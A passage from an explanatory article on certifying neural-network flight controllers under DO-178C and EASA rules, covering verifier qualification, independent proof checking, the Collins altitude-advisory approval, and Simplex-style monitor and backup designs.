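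The safety case also has to show that the verifier can be trusted. DO-178C requires engineers to *qualify* a tool if it replaces or automates a check and nobody verifies its output. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels of rigour. The strictest levels apply to tools that could put an error into the flight software, such as code generators. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it would need one of the two lowest levels. The lowest level mainly requires engineers to show that the tool does what the project needs. The next level also requires evidence about the tool's own requirements, and it applies if engineers use the result to skip other checks on level A or B software.

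Even this could be hard for a research program such as α,β-CROWN, which changes from year to year and depends on large software libraries. The false proofs from other verifiers in the 2025 competition show why an authority would ask for it. Checking the output independently may be easier. EASA's September paper applies this principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. For a sector-bound certificate, a short program can check the matrix. For branch and bound, the verifier could save its list of boxes and bounds, and a simple second program could recompute the bounds with outward rounding. At a millisecond per box, 29 million boxes would take about eight hours. Engineers might then have to qualify the second program, but it would be much smaller.

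The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their decisions. A Lyapunov proof does not meet this demand, because it shows that the loop converges but not why the network chose a particular command. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model is not possible. A proven stability region could support such measures, for example by setting the limit at which a monitor switches controllers.

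### What authorities have accepted so far

The clearest example of acceptance is a small advisory network that Collins Aerospace trained to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its intended conditions, the training data and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can meet the existing rules, without relaxing the usual requirements.

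This shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but the recommendation affects the aircraft's motion only if the pilot acts on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no approval of a neural network in a fast control loop. The F-15 and F-16 flights with neural networks in the previous section were tests, which don't require the evidence needed for airline service. EASA also uses special conditions for early projects, and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. But the systems Ryan describes from EASA's September 2026 conference help people compare options, analyse safety reports or work through certification requirements.

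The first neural controller to gain approval may therefore have a conventional backup. For small aircraft, practice F3269 from the standards body ASTM covers the use of monitors and backups to limit the behaviour of complex functions. ARP4754B can also allow different levels for independent parts of a system. If either of two parts alone can prevent a catastrophe, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to level C. In a Simplex design, the monitor and backup could then be level A and the network level C.

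Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA currently allows no reduction in level simply because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to negotiate whether a proven backup justifies an exception. A Lyapunov certificate for the network itself could strengthen the application, but under the present limits it would not be enough to get a neural controller approved at level A.
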